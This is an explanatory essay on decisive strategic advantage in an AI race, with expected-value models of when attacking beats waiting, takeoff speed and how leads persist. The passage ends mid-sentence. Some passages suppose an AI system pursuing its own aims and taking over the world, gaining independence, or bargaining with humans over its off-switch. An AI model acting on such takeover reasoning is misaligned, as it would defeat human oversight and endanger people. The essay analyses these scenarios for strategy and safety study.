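# How large a technological lead makes attack rational, and how the attacker's values change the answer

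## What a decisive strategic advantage is

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other assets is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor could be a state, an alliance, a company or an AI system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about what might follow if machines came to exceed human ability in nearly every domain. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes the definition above from the book.

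Most of the later writing is about AI. Many writers expect AI to speed up research, including AI research, and so to open gaps between rivals faster than earlier technologies did. Some use other names for the same idea. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), an essay that urges the United States to stay ahead of China, refers to a decisive economic and military advantage, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority". Bostrom's definition doesn't require AI, though, and a monopoly on some other weapon could meet it.

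### Domination and the singleton

The earlier idea of a "singleton" helps clarify what "domination" would mean. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

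A singleton is one possible result of a decisive strategic advantage, but either can exist without the other. Bostrom allows for singletons that arise without conquest, from shared values or a self-enforcing moral code. An actor may also have the means to dominate and not use them. The two ideas are connected because an agency with a decisive lead could make its position last by using its technology to stop others from catching up, above all in the fields on which its security depends.

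Definitions differ in how much of this staying power they require. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how a country ahead in AI might reassure others, requires that the holder be able to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require only that whoever controls the AI systems can use them to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. The difference matters to anyone weighing an attack, because victory is worth less if the victor must fight the same rivals again in ten years.

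### An advantage over whom?

How large a technological lead must be to give a decisive strategic advantage depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

The conquests of Cortés and Pizarro are a less clear case. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, one commenter cited them as an example because each man overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred soldiers. Others objected that epidemics greatly weakened the empires and that local enemies of the Aztecs and Incas joined the Spanish in large numbers. Both sides have a point. Bostrom's definition counts "other advantages" along with technology, which would include immunity to smallpox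 and willing allies, but these were advantages only in that setting, and the same few hundred men could not have conquered France.

The opposition may also be everyone else combined. In a contribution to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a small group with a better technology normally does research more slowly than the rest of the world, and so loses its lead. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A commenter replied that the team would not have to outproduce the whole world economy if it could overpower a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

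Grace also cautions that the copies of an AI program might together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different owners with different purposes could control them. She thinks control of new technologies is usually spread out in this way.

### Major, decisive and overwhelming

An actor may be able to cause a global catastrophe without being able to dominate the world. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a level of technology and other assets sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning a risk that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million or more people. Advantages of this size already exist. Sotala points out that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third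 world war with only human intelligence. But no nuclear power has a decisive advantage, because none can dominate the others.

Sotala wanted the lower category because an AI system might attack too early, fail to take over, and still kill hundreds of millions of people. An analyst who looked only for decisive advantages would miss this danger.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, distinguishes two levels of extreme advantage that most authors treat as one. He calls an advantage decisive when its holder has a negligible chance of failing to achieve its strategic objectives against any adversary. He calls it overwhelming when the holder can also achieve them with negligible losses of its own. His example of an advantage that is decisive but not overwhelming is a United States that is nearly certain to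 prevail over China. The confrontation could still pull resources away from explosive economic growth and forfeit the gains from trade. If some Chinese nuclear weapons survived, it would also put American cities at risk.

Much of the literature does not distinguish a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026) survey expert opinion and describe a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the leader in an AI race will at some point be able to neutralise any adversary quickly and with little or no loss to itself. They call this a decisive strategic advantage, but in Delaney's vocabulary it is an overwhelming one, which takes correspondingly more evidence to establish. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives a reason to doubt that the leader's losses would be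 so small. An AI system that could simulate a war accurately might find the route through prepared defences that minimises the attacker's losses, but those losses would still be substantial.

### Three ways to measure a lead

People describe leads in months, in capability, or in the result they would expect from a fight. The three can point in different directions.

Technological leads are most often measured in months, which is the least informative unit. Aschenbrenner, quoted in the 2025 preprint of *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, argues that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI progress becomes fast enough, because those months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Delaney argues that the gap in capabilities matters, since there is no threshold at which arriving a week earlier brings supremacy. On this view, China is unlikely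 to lose its standing if its systems stay nearly as good as America's.

Capability has several components. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study that models competition between two economies, tracks separate gaps in the quality of the technology, in how intensively each side has deployed it, and in hardware. A country may have the best system in the laboratory but fewer machines to run it on than its rival.

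The same lead in time gives a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. Suppose one state is six months ahead of another and both follow the same path. If capability, on some agreed index, doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the other state. If AI systems take over the research and capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable.

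If the lagging state has a nuclear arsenal, a much more advanced attacker might try to disable it, for example with miniature drones that block the launch mechanisms, but Delaney judges complete success unlikely. Dozens of warheads might remain. A leading state 64 times as capable could then win the war but lose its largest cities, which few governments would call a victory. Its lead is modest when measured in time and crushing when measured by the index, but the expected result of a fight suggests that it may be unable to use that lead.

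Of the three, only the expected result bears directly on the decision to attack, and it is also the hardest to observe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Rivals may therefore reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Two states could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

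### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

RAND's *Striking First* (2006), which Karl Mueller and four colleagues wrote for the United States Air Force, sets out the traditional distinction between pre-emptive and preventive attacks. An attack is pre-emptive when the attacker strikes first because it believes the adversary is about to strike. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. In a preventive attack, the threat is less immediate, but the attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later, usually because it expects the military balance to shift in the enemy's favour. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were both preventive.

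Truly pre-emptive attacks can legally count as self-defence, but preventive ones usually cannot, so governments have a motive to call preventive attacks pre-emptive. The American National Security Strategy of 2002, for example, used "preemption" for strikes against threats that were not yet imminent. RAND adopted "anticipatory attack" to cover both kinds.

Writers on AI often use "pre-emptive" just as loosely. Delaney, for example, discusses "pre-emptive" attacks on a rival's AI programme, where the attacker fears what the rival will be able to do once the programme succeeds. Strictly speaking, these attacks are preventive. So are most of the attacks in the debate over decisive advantage, because the attacker usually fears a coming shift in the balance of power rather than an imminent attack.

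Some attacks fit neither description. RAND describes both kinds as offensive strategies that states carry out for defensive reasons, and a conqueror who faces no threat and expects none has no defensive reason. Motives can also be mixed. A state may want to dominate its rivals and also expect its lead to fade, which gives it a reason to attack before that happens.

### Who the attacker might be

Rendall and colleagues describe dangers of an AI race that, between them, involve three different attackers.

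One possible attacker is the leading state, which has to decide whether to use its lead. If superintelligence gave that state a decisive advantage, it could replace the present order, in which no authority stands above governments, with a hierarchy that it headed.

A state that is falling behind may also attack, even if it has no hope of dominating anyone. It fears that a rival will use a decisive advantage to undermine its survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling." Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI for this reason, and think it especially plausible when the leading state cannot credibly promise to hold back.

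Delaney lists options for such a state, ranging from deniable cyberattacks on data centres to desperate measures such as nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across a continent. He puts the chance that dynamics of this kind will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25%, the product of three estimates: 70% that China comes to expect near-total disempowerment, 60% that it then attacks effectively enough to cause such a delay, and 60% that the United States then backs down. These estimates are one analyst's judgement, but they illustrate that a state in this position can gain from an attack that only buys time. It may therefore have reason to attack even with no technological lead.

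The remaining attacker is an AI system pursuing its own aims. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence outside human control might end up at the top of the hierarchy. An AI system would not need to wait for a decisive advantage before attacking. Sotala imagines two AI systems that could each take over the world given enough preparation. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first, so either might act on a small chance of success if it expected that chance to shrink. An AI system might also have a more limited goal, such as gaining enough independence to resist a takeover by a stronger system.

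### Having the means and using them

Bostrom distinguished having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* includes both in its definition, which requires "plausible political will" as well as ability. It argues that a weapon its owner would never use can hardly count. Pimpale's example is a pathogen that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might accept that outcome and a democracy would not, so the same pathogen could give the group a decisive advantage but not the democracy.

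The example is good, but it counts against the definition he draws from it. If "decisive" includes willingness, the definition partly settles whether a holder would attack before anyone has looked at the holder's reasons. The term is more useful if it describes only what an actor can do, which leaves the difference between the terrorist and the democracy as something to explain.

A decisive strategic advantage gives its holder the means to dominate, but using them may not be rational. Delaney allows that the United States, even with such an advantage, might find that disempowering China was not worth it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a retelling of Bostrom's chapter, suggests that an AI system in a similar position might face fewer of the considerations that restrain human governments,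 such as a reluctance to stake everything on a gamble. The question is how large a lead must be before its holder does better by attacking than by waiting, and how far the answer depends on who the holder is and what it wants.

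## When attacking is worth more than waiting

Suppose an attacker can either strike now or wait. If it strikes, it wins with probability p and otherwise loses. To compare its options, it has to put a value on three situations, all on the same scale, such as a share of the world's resources:

- The value of victory (V) is what the attacker expects to have after winning, less everything that winning cost it.
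- The value of defeat (F) is what it expects to have after a failed attack, counting whatever it later recovers.
- The value of waiting (W) is what it expects to have if it doesn't attack now.

An attack brings V with probability p and F with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth pV + (1 − p)F. Attacking is worth more than waiting when

pV + (1 − p)F > W.

Subtracting F from both sides gives p(V − F) > W − F. Provided victory is better than defeat, we can divide by V − F. The result is the threshold probability, the chance of victory above which an attack pays:

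p* = (W − F)/(V − F).

The same rule can be stated as a bet. The attacker risks W − F to gain V − W, so it needs odds of success better than (W − F) to (V − W).

Political scientists use similar rules. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) assumes that a state wins everything in dispute with probability p and bears a cost c whether it wins or loses, so war is worth p − c. In the terms above, V is 1 − c, F is −c, and p* is W + c. Because c measures costs relative to the possible gains, it can be large even for a war that does little damage, if there is little to win. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, assumes instead that war destroys some fraction of the total, the winner takes the rest, and the loser gets nothing. If war destroys 20% and the odds are even, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a party should prefer it only if it now has less than 0.4. This is the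 rule above with F set to zero, and keeping F as a separate term allows for attackers that survive a defeat.

### What moves the threshold

As long as W lies between F and V, p* rises when waiting becomes more attractive and falls when victory or defeat becomes more attractive. Karl Mueller, who was lead author on RAND's *Striking First*, describes three ways to discourage attacks on AI projects in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They correspond to the terms of the rule. A state can protect its facilities, which lowers the attacker's p. It can threaten to retaliate, which lowers both V and F and so raises p*. Or it can reassure its rival and offer it benefits, which raises W and therefore p*.

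W is the least obvious term because it covers everything the attacker expects from the future. A state that is behind may still value waiting highly. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human abilities in all areas) first if they expect China to make better use of it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. The first motive reflects a high V and the second a low W.

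### A base case

As a base case, take an attacker that holds half the world's resources and expects to keep them if it waits, so W = 0.5. Victory would give it everything (V = 1), and defeat would leave it with a twentieth (F = 0.05). Then

p* = (0.5 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) = 0.45/0.95 ≈ 0.47.

The attacker risks 0.45 to gain 0.5, so it can accept slightly worse than even odds. These assumptions favor attacking, because the attacker loses nothing if it wins and cares only about its average share.

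To turn the threshold into a required lead, we need a curve that gives the chance of victory for each size of lead. The one below is invented:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−0.25(L − 12))).

L is the lead in months and exp is the exponential function. An attacker with no lead has about a 5% chance of winning. This rises to 18% with a lead of six months, 50% with twelve, 82% with eighteen and 95% with twenty-four. The number 12 sets the lead at which the odds are even, and 0.25 sets how quickly they improve as the lead grows.

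Solving for the lead at which p equals p* gives

required lead = 12 + 4 ln((W − F)/(V − W)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the base case this is 12 + 4 ln(0.9), or about 11.6 months.

The curve only illustrates the method. The real relation between lead and victory depends on the weapons and the defences. If an even chance of victory required a three-year lead, the same attacker would need a lead of 35.6 months for attacking to be worth more than waiting. The comparisons between attackers are more useful than the months themselves. Each row of the table changes one term of the base case.

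| Attacker | W | V | F | p* | Required lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 11.6 months |
| Expects more from waiting | 0.6 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 13.3 months |
| Keeps more after defeat | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 9.2 months |
| Pays for victory | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 13.6 months |
| Pays heavily for victory | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 18.0 months |
| Barely gains from victory | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 27.2 months |
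| Loses by winning | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.13 | None |

### When no lead is enough

In the last row, p* is above 1. No chance of victory can be that high, so no lead makes the attack rational. Even an attack that is certain to succeed is worth only V, and if V is below W, the attacker does better by waiting. A rational actor may therefore have a decisive strategic advantage and never use it.

The amount of damage needed to deter an attacker depends on what the attacker already has. In Goldstein's model, a party with half the total gains nothing from winning a war that destroys the other half. A party with a tenth would gain from winning any war that destroyed less than nine tenths. If both count only their own share, destruction therefore deters the well-off more easily than the badly off.

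A bigger lead may also reduce the attacker's losses from winning. Suppose those losses are so large with a two-year lead that V is 0.45, but with a three-year lead V is 0.8. The attacker should wait at two years, even though its chance of winning is 95%, and attack at three. This is why Delaney's distinction between a decisive advantage and an overwhelming one matters in practice. The claim that no lead is enough holds only if V stays below W however large the lead becomes, either because some of the losses don't shrink or because the attacker objects to the conquest itself.

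The choice between attacking and waiting still matters when one side is vastly stronger. Goldstein thinks models of this kind don't apply in that case, because the costs of conflict shrink towards nothing, as they do when humans step on anthills. Bargaining does become irrelevant, but the attacker still has to decide whether to wait. When p is close to 1, F hardly matters and the attacker only has to compare V with W, so the decision depends more on what the attacker wants as the contest becomes more lopsided.

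Some attacks are worth trying even with little chance of success. Mueller notes in Kreps and colleagues that if an attack requires and risks little, there is little reason not to try it, even when it will probably fail. This would be true of some attacks on AI projects, unlike most conventional warfare. Suppose a deniable act of sabotage would raise a state's expected share from 0.5 to 0.6 if it worked and lower it to 0.49 if it didn't. The threshold p* is then 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. If waiting looks no better than defeat, p* falls to zero or below, and an attack with any chance of victory is worth making. Mueller's example of such strategic desperation is Japan in 1941.

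### Whose values count

The rule assumes a single decision-maker, as do many formal models of the AI race. For example, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) treats each of two countries as one player choosing whether to speed up its AI development. Real governments are less unified, so a prediction of whether a country will attack should use the values of whoever can order the attack. Fearon mentions, but sets aside, wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Suppose victory is worth 1 to a ruler who counts only the territory gained, but 0.45 to the country once deaths and ruined cities are included. With the other terms as in the base case, a lead of 11.6 months is enough to justify the attack for the ruler, but no lead is enough for the country.

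The attacker's values can also change while its lead stays the same. New leaders may take office, and existing ones may become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the "type shift problem". Even if a rival has correctly worked out the current government's threshold for attacking, it can't assume the next government will have the same one.

It may be unclear whether AI systems would act as a single attacker. Goldstein suggests that they might make joint decisions, for example through online polls or very large corporations, but could also fight as loosely coordinated guerrillas within a human state. In that case each system has its own V, F and W. A system may need much better odds than the group as a whole to justify attacking if it would get only a small part of a joint victory and humans would delete it after a defeat.

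### When the odds are uncertain

An attacker doesn't know p exactly, but it needs only a best estimate to apply the rule. If it thinks p is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, it should act as if p were 50%, which is just high enough to justify attacking in the base case. Uncertainty alone doesn't stop a rational attacker, although it may be a reason to gather information first.

Errors are a more serious problem. RAND's *Striking First* describes how German leaders in 1914 overestimated the growth of Russian power, so they thought time was running out and underestimated W. For AI, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay on deterrence between AI powers, expresses doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Goldstein adds that even with good test results,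 nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice benchmark into a chance of victory. Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, and some human weapons, such as pathogens, might not harm a machine.

I think these are good reasons to distrust anyone's estimate of p, but weaker reasons to expect restraint. A government can attack on a bad estimate, and the closer it is to its threshold, the smaller the error needed to trigger an attack. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) therefore treats the gap between the value of waiting and the value of striking as a measure of how reliable deterrence is. A wide gap also gives leaders more reason to guard against false alarms and unauthorised attacks by subordinates. In the base case, the gap is 0.28 at a lead of six months and 0.03 at eleven months.

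### The other side's choices

Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, was studying nuclear powers, each of which had to consider that the other might strike first. His threshold, the "critical risk", is the chance of an enemy strike above which striking first is better than waiting, whereas p* is a chance of winning. If a state values peace at 100, striking first at 60 and being struck first at 0, its critical risk is (100 − 60)/(100 − 0), or 40%.

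The danger of being attacked lowers W. If peace would leave the base-case attacker with 0.5 and an enemy first strike would leave it with 0.1, a 20% chance of such a strike lowers W to 0.42 and p* from 0.47 to 0.39. The enemy may be making the same calculation. Ellsberg warned that placing vulnerable American missiles in Europe could make a Soviet attack more likely, because the missiles would be dangerous if the United States fired first but easy to destroy if it didn't. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding pre-emptive strikes to a model of the American-Chinese AI race makes it less stable.

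The rival can also offer a deal. In Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100, and either can start a war that would cost each of them $20. With even odds, war is worth $30 to each party, so both would prefer any split between $31 and $69. In the base case, an attacker with an eighteen-month lead could expect about 0.83 from war. A rival that conceded that much in advance would keep about 0.17, roughly what it could expect from fighting, and would avoid the damage. If the attacker trusted the offer, its W would rise to 0.83, and attacking would no longer be better than waiting.

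The rule therefore shows when attacking beats the available alternative, but this doesn't fully explain why wars happen. Fearon argues that rational states fail to reach deals that would avoid war mainly because they have reasons to bluff about their strength or because they can't trust each other to keep the bargain. Goldstein thinks trust would be especially hard to establish between humans and AI systems, because any concession over an off-switch or an AI system's right to improve itself would make one side stronger in the next negotiation.

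### Other outcomes, other ways of deciding

Wars don't always end in victory or defeat. Each other possible outcome adds its probability multiplied by its value to the expected value of attacking. If the base case includes a 30% chance of a stalemate worth 0.3 to the attacker, the chance of outright victory needed to justify attacking falls from 47% to 39%, because some of the failures are less bad. A possible outcome that ruined both sides would raise the required chance of victory.

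The rule also assumes that the attacker judges a gamble by its average result. Many people would refuse to stake half the world on a coin toss even if the average slightly favoured them. Ellsberg dealt with this by using utilities, numbers chosen so that the option with the highest average is the one the decision-maker prefers. The formula is the same, but V, F and W now measure utility instead of resources, and risk aversion raises p*. The formula doesn't fit an attacker that cares only about avoiding the worst possible result. If defeat is worse than anything that could follow from waiting, such an attacker won't attack while any chance of defeat remains.

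A government with a moral objection to attacking may count the deaths it would cause as a loss, which lowers V and F. Or it may hold that attacking first is wrong whatever the consequences, in which case no lead would make it attack and the formula doesn't apply. Legal objections usually count as losses, since, as RAND notes, the illegality of most preventive wars makes them much more politically damaging. The two kinds of government may behave identically for decades, but if waiting becomes dangerous enough, only the one that weighs deaths against other losses might attack.

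## How a lead in time becomes a chance of victory

The base case used an invented curve to convert months of lead directly into a chance of victory. In practice, an attacker has to use the extra months to develop better technology and turn that technology into weapons its forces can use, and those weapons have to give it good odds in a fight. Failure at any of these steps can make a long lead useless, though under some conditions a short lead can produce an overwhelming advantage.

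### The length of the takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "takeoff" for the transition from roughly human-level machines to vastly superhuman ones. He argues that how much one project's lead over another matters depends on how long the lead is relative to the takeoff. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together and none is likely to get an overwhelming lead. If takeoff is of intermediate length, either outcome is possible.

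To see how large the gaps might be, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
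| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb fits the more advanced design the Soviet Union tested in 1955, rather than its 1953 device. All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. If AI projects are spaced like these, the speed of takeoff determines whether the leader pulls away.

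A six-month lead can be enough to win even when takeoff lasts a year. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence in month twelve, while the follower, which started six months later, reaches the crossover only in month fifteen.

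The example works because the growth rate rises over time. Under steady exponential growth, a six-month lead always gives the same ratio of capabilities. If capability instead grows in inverse proportion to the time remaining before some date, a leader twelve months from that date is 1.5 times as capable as a follower six months behind it. The ratio is 2 when the leader is six months away and 7 when it is one month away. Growth would have to slow at some physical limit, and the follower would then catch up, so the leader may have its largest advantage only briefly.

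### Can a slow takeoff be enough?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single project might come to dominate even without a fast takeoff. He accepted Christiano's forecast that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage.

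He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have outranked the entire world of 1910 by about 400 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, where a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. (The base-case curve has the same mathematical form as the Elo scale, with each extra month of lead worth about 43 points.) He infers that if a thirty-year lead was enough then, a lead of 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and 0.3 years when it is 100 times faster.

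He argued that a project could build such a lead without out-inventing everyone else. It would use all public discoveries and keep its own secret, so it would have more ideas to work with than any rival. Leaks and spying would not speed up a hundredfold, because they depend on people and institutions. He also expected that investors would not suddenly demand quick profits, since DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, had lost money for years.

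The analogy is shaky because a Germany transported to 1910 would bring its factories and 80 million people, whereas a company thirty years ahead of its rivals has only its own staff and machines. Kokotajlo also equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of progress at the old pace, but his own multiplier gives 5 to 50 years. Six months would equal thirty years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

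Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the project is three years ahead. If AI raises the rival's pace to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months.

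If every project kept all its ideas secret, the leader would speed up too and stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. But most of the ideas a project uses come from outside. If 90% of them are public, the leader's advantage in time shrinks, as the gap in seconds would if a strong wind were pushing both cars.

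When progress speeds up tenfold, the project's lead and the lead it needs for domination both shrink tenfold. At the old pace, the project had a lead of three years and needed thirty. At the new pace it has 0.3 years and needs three, so it still has a tenth of what it needs. Acceleration alone brings it no closer to domination, and it has to add to its private stock of ideas much faster than before. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and that the more widely progress is spread, the less likely a decisive advantage becomes.

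Kokotajlo didn't give up the possibility altogether. He thought it would probably be enough for one company to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about companies and other small groups. Kokotajlo imagined such a group taking over a government from within, by lobbying and subterfuge, rather than fighting it.

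### From months to capability

Rival AI projects may be much closer together than most projects in Bostrom's table. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Sytsma of RAND points out that such efficiency gains can close a capability gap even if the gap in computing hardware remains.

Converting a lead in months into a lead in capability requires a rate of progress. One possible measure of capability is the length of the software tasks a model can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every three and a half months, a model with a three-month lead can complete tasks 2^(3/3.5), or about 1.8, times as long as its rival can, and a model with a six-month lead can complete tasks about 3.3 times as long.

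Task length doesn't measure military power, so a country whose models can handle software tasks 1.8 times as long doesn't have an army 1.8 times as strong. On the base-case curve, a three-month lead would give a 10% chance of victory, far below the 47% that the attacker needs. But that curve is based on the assumption that a 50% chance requires a one-year lead. If progress were four times as fast and every other step in the chain sped up to match, the required lead would fall from 11.6 months to 2.9, and a three-month lead would be just enough.

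### How long a lead lasts

Technological leads have usually faded. England passed laws to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but spies and entrepreneurs got the designs past customs. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, but technology now spreads much faster. Just knowing that something can be done also helps rivals, because they no longer risk spending years on something impossible.

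Bostrom gives two reasons why AI might be different. A follower that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, and an AI system made of loyal parts has no disgruntled employees for a rival to recruit. But a thief can copy a finished model. In *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay series that includes *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that American laboratories could have an advantage in algorithms equivalent to a computing cluster ten times larger and still lose all of that advantage to Chinese espionage.

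RAND's study of economic competition, by Sytsma, models the question with a leader and a follower. The gap in the quality of their AI tends to close as the follower imitates the leader, and the gap in how widely they use it tends to close as well. But each gap can also feed the other. Wider use produces experience that improves the technology, and better technology gets wider use. In the simplest version, where hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if

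βρ > ab,

where β is the effect of use on quality, ρ is the effect of quality on use, and a and b are the rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves. If both gaps close at a rate of 0.2 a year, ab is 0.04. With strong feedback (β = ρ = 0.9) the left side is 0.81 and the lead grows. With weak feedback (β = ρ = 0.1) it is 0.01 and the lead fades.

A lead can also grow if better AI directly speeds up AI research, or if the leader spends its extra income on computing hardware faster than the follower can. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with initial leads of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The two economies converged in only 20% to 24% of runs, whatever the length of the lead. A longer lead mainly widened the eventual gap. When investment responded quickly to opportunities, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years in 46% of runs with a 3-month lead and 62%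 of runs with a 24-month lead.

These percentages mostly reflect the model's assumptions. In 96% of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap, better AI was directly speeding up AI progress. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any positive value makes the lead grow, so five eighths of the runs were bound to diverge from the start. The model is more useful for showing how much this feedback matters. In one scenario, the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own, then does all it can to restrict the leader's research and hardware. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without the feedback, but in only 12% of cases with it.

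Even the faster route is slow for an arms race. Sytsma estimates that reaching the hundredfold gap takes a median of about ten years when AI accelerates its own progress, and about fourteen and a half when it doesn't. A state that planned to dominate by outgrowing its rivals would have to hold them off for most of that time. Sytsma also cautions that the model tracks income, not military or geopolitical power.

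### From capability to weapons

Shulman (2011) expected advanced AI to affect military power mainly through an extreme acceleration in the development of new capabilities. Aschenbrenner similarly imagines a century of military progress within a decade, from horses and rifles to stealth aircraft. A better AI system is not much of a weapon by itself. Shulman observed that drones had not greatly changed the balance between leading militaries, since a state slightly behind could still defend itself or deter attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

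An attacker would still have to build and deploy those weapons. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists several obstacles. A new weapon may need a great deal of energy, or physical experiments that greater intelligence cannot speed up. The armed forces may struggle to integrate it, and it may fail the first time they use it in a real attack. The obstacles differ by weapon. A nuclear programme needs enriched uranium or plutonium, while a cyberattack needs only computers. An attacker whose advantage lies in hacking can therefore use it much sooner than one whose advantage lies in missile design.

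The time needed to develop a weapon does not necessarily shrink a lead. Suppose a weapon takes two years to design, test and build, and the rival is one year behind. If both sides need the full two years, the leader will still finish a year before the rival. But the rival has those two years to notice the project and prepare a defence, or to attack first. It may also save time by copying. If stolen designs cut the rival's development time from twenty-four months to fifteen, the lead falls from a year to three months.

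### The arithmetic of size

Victory depends on how many weapons a side has as well as how good they are, so a small attacker needs a larger technological lead than a big one. Even the 10,000-fold gain in productivity that Christiano mentioned in Katja Grace's reading group would only make a billion-dollar team as productive as a $10 trillion economy, about a tenth of world output today. A country with a quarter of the world's output would need only a threefold gain to match everyone else combined.

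Christiano saw few ways around this for a small group. It might steal resources instead of producing them, but he thought governments were more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the reverse. The relative value of resources might also change abruptly. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the economy, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He considered this unlikely, partly because it would require others not to anticipate the change.

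Lanchester's square law, which the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, shows how numbers trade off against quality in battle. Let A and B be the sizes of two forces. Each unit of A destroys a units of B per day, and each unit of B destroys b units of A. Then
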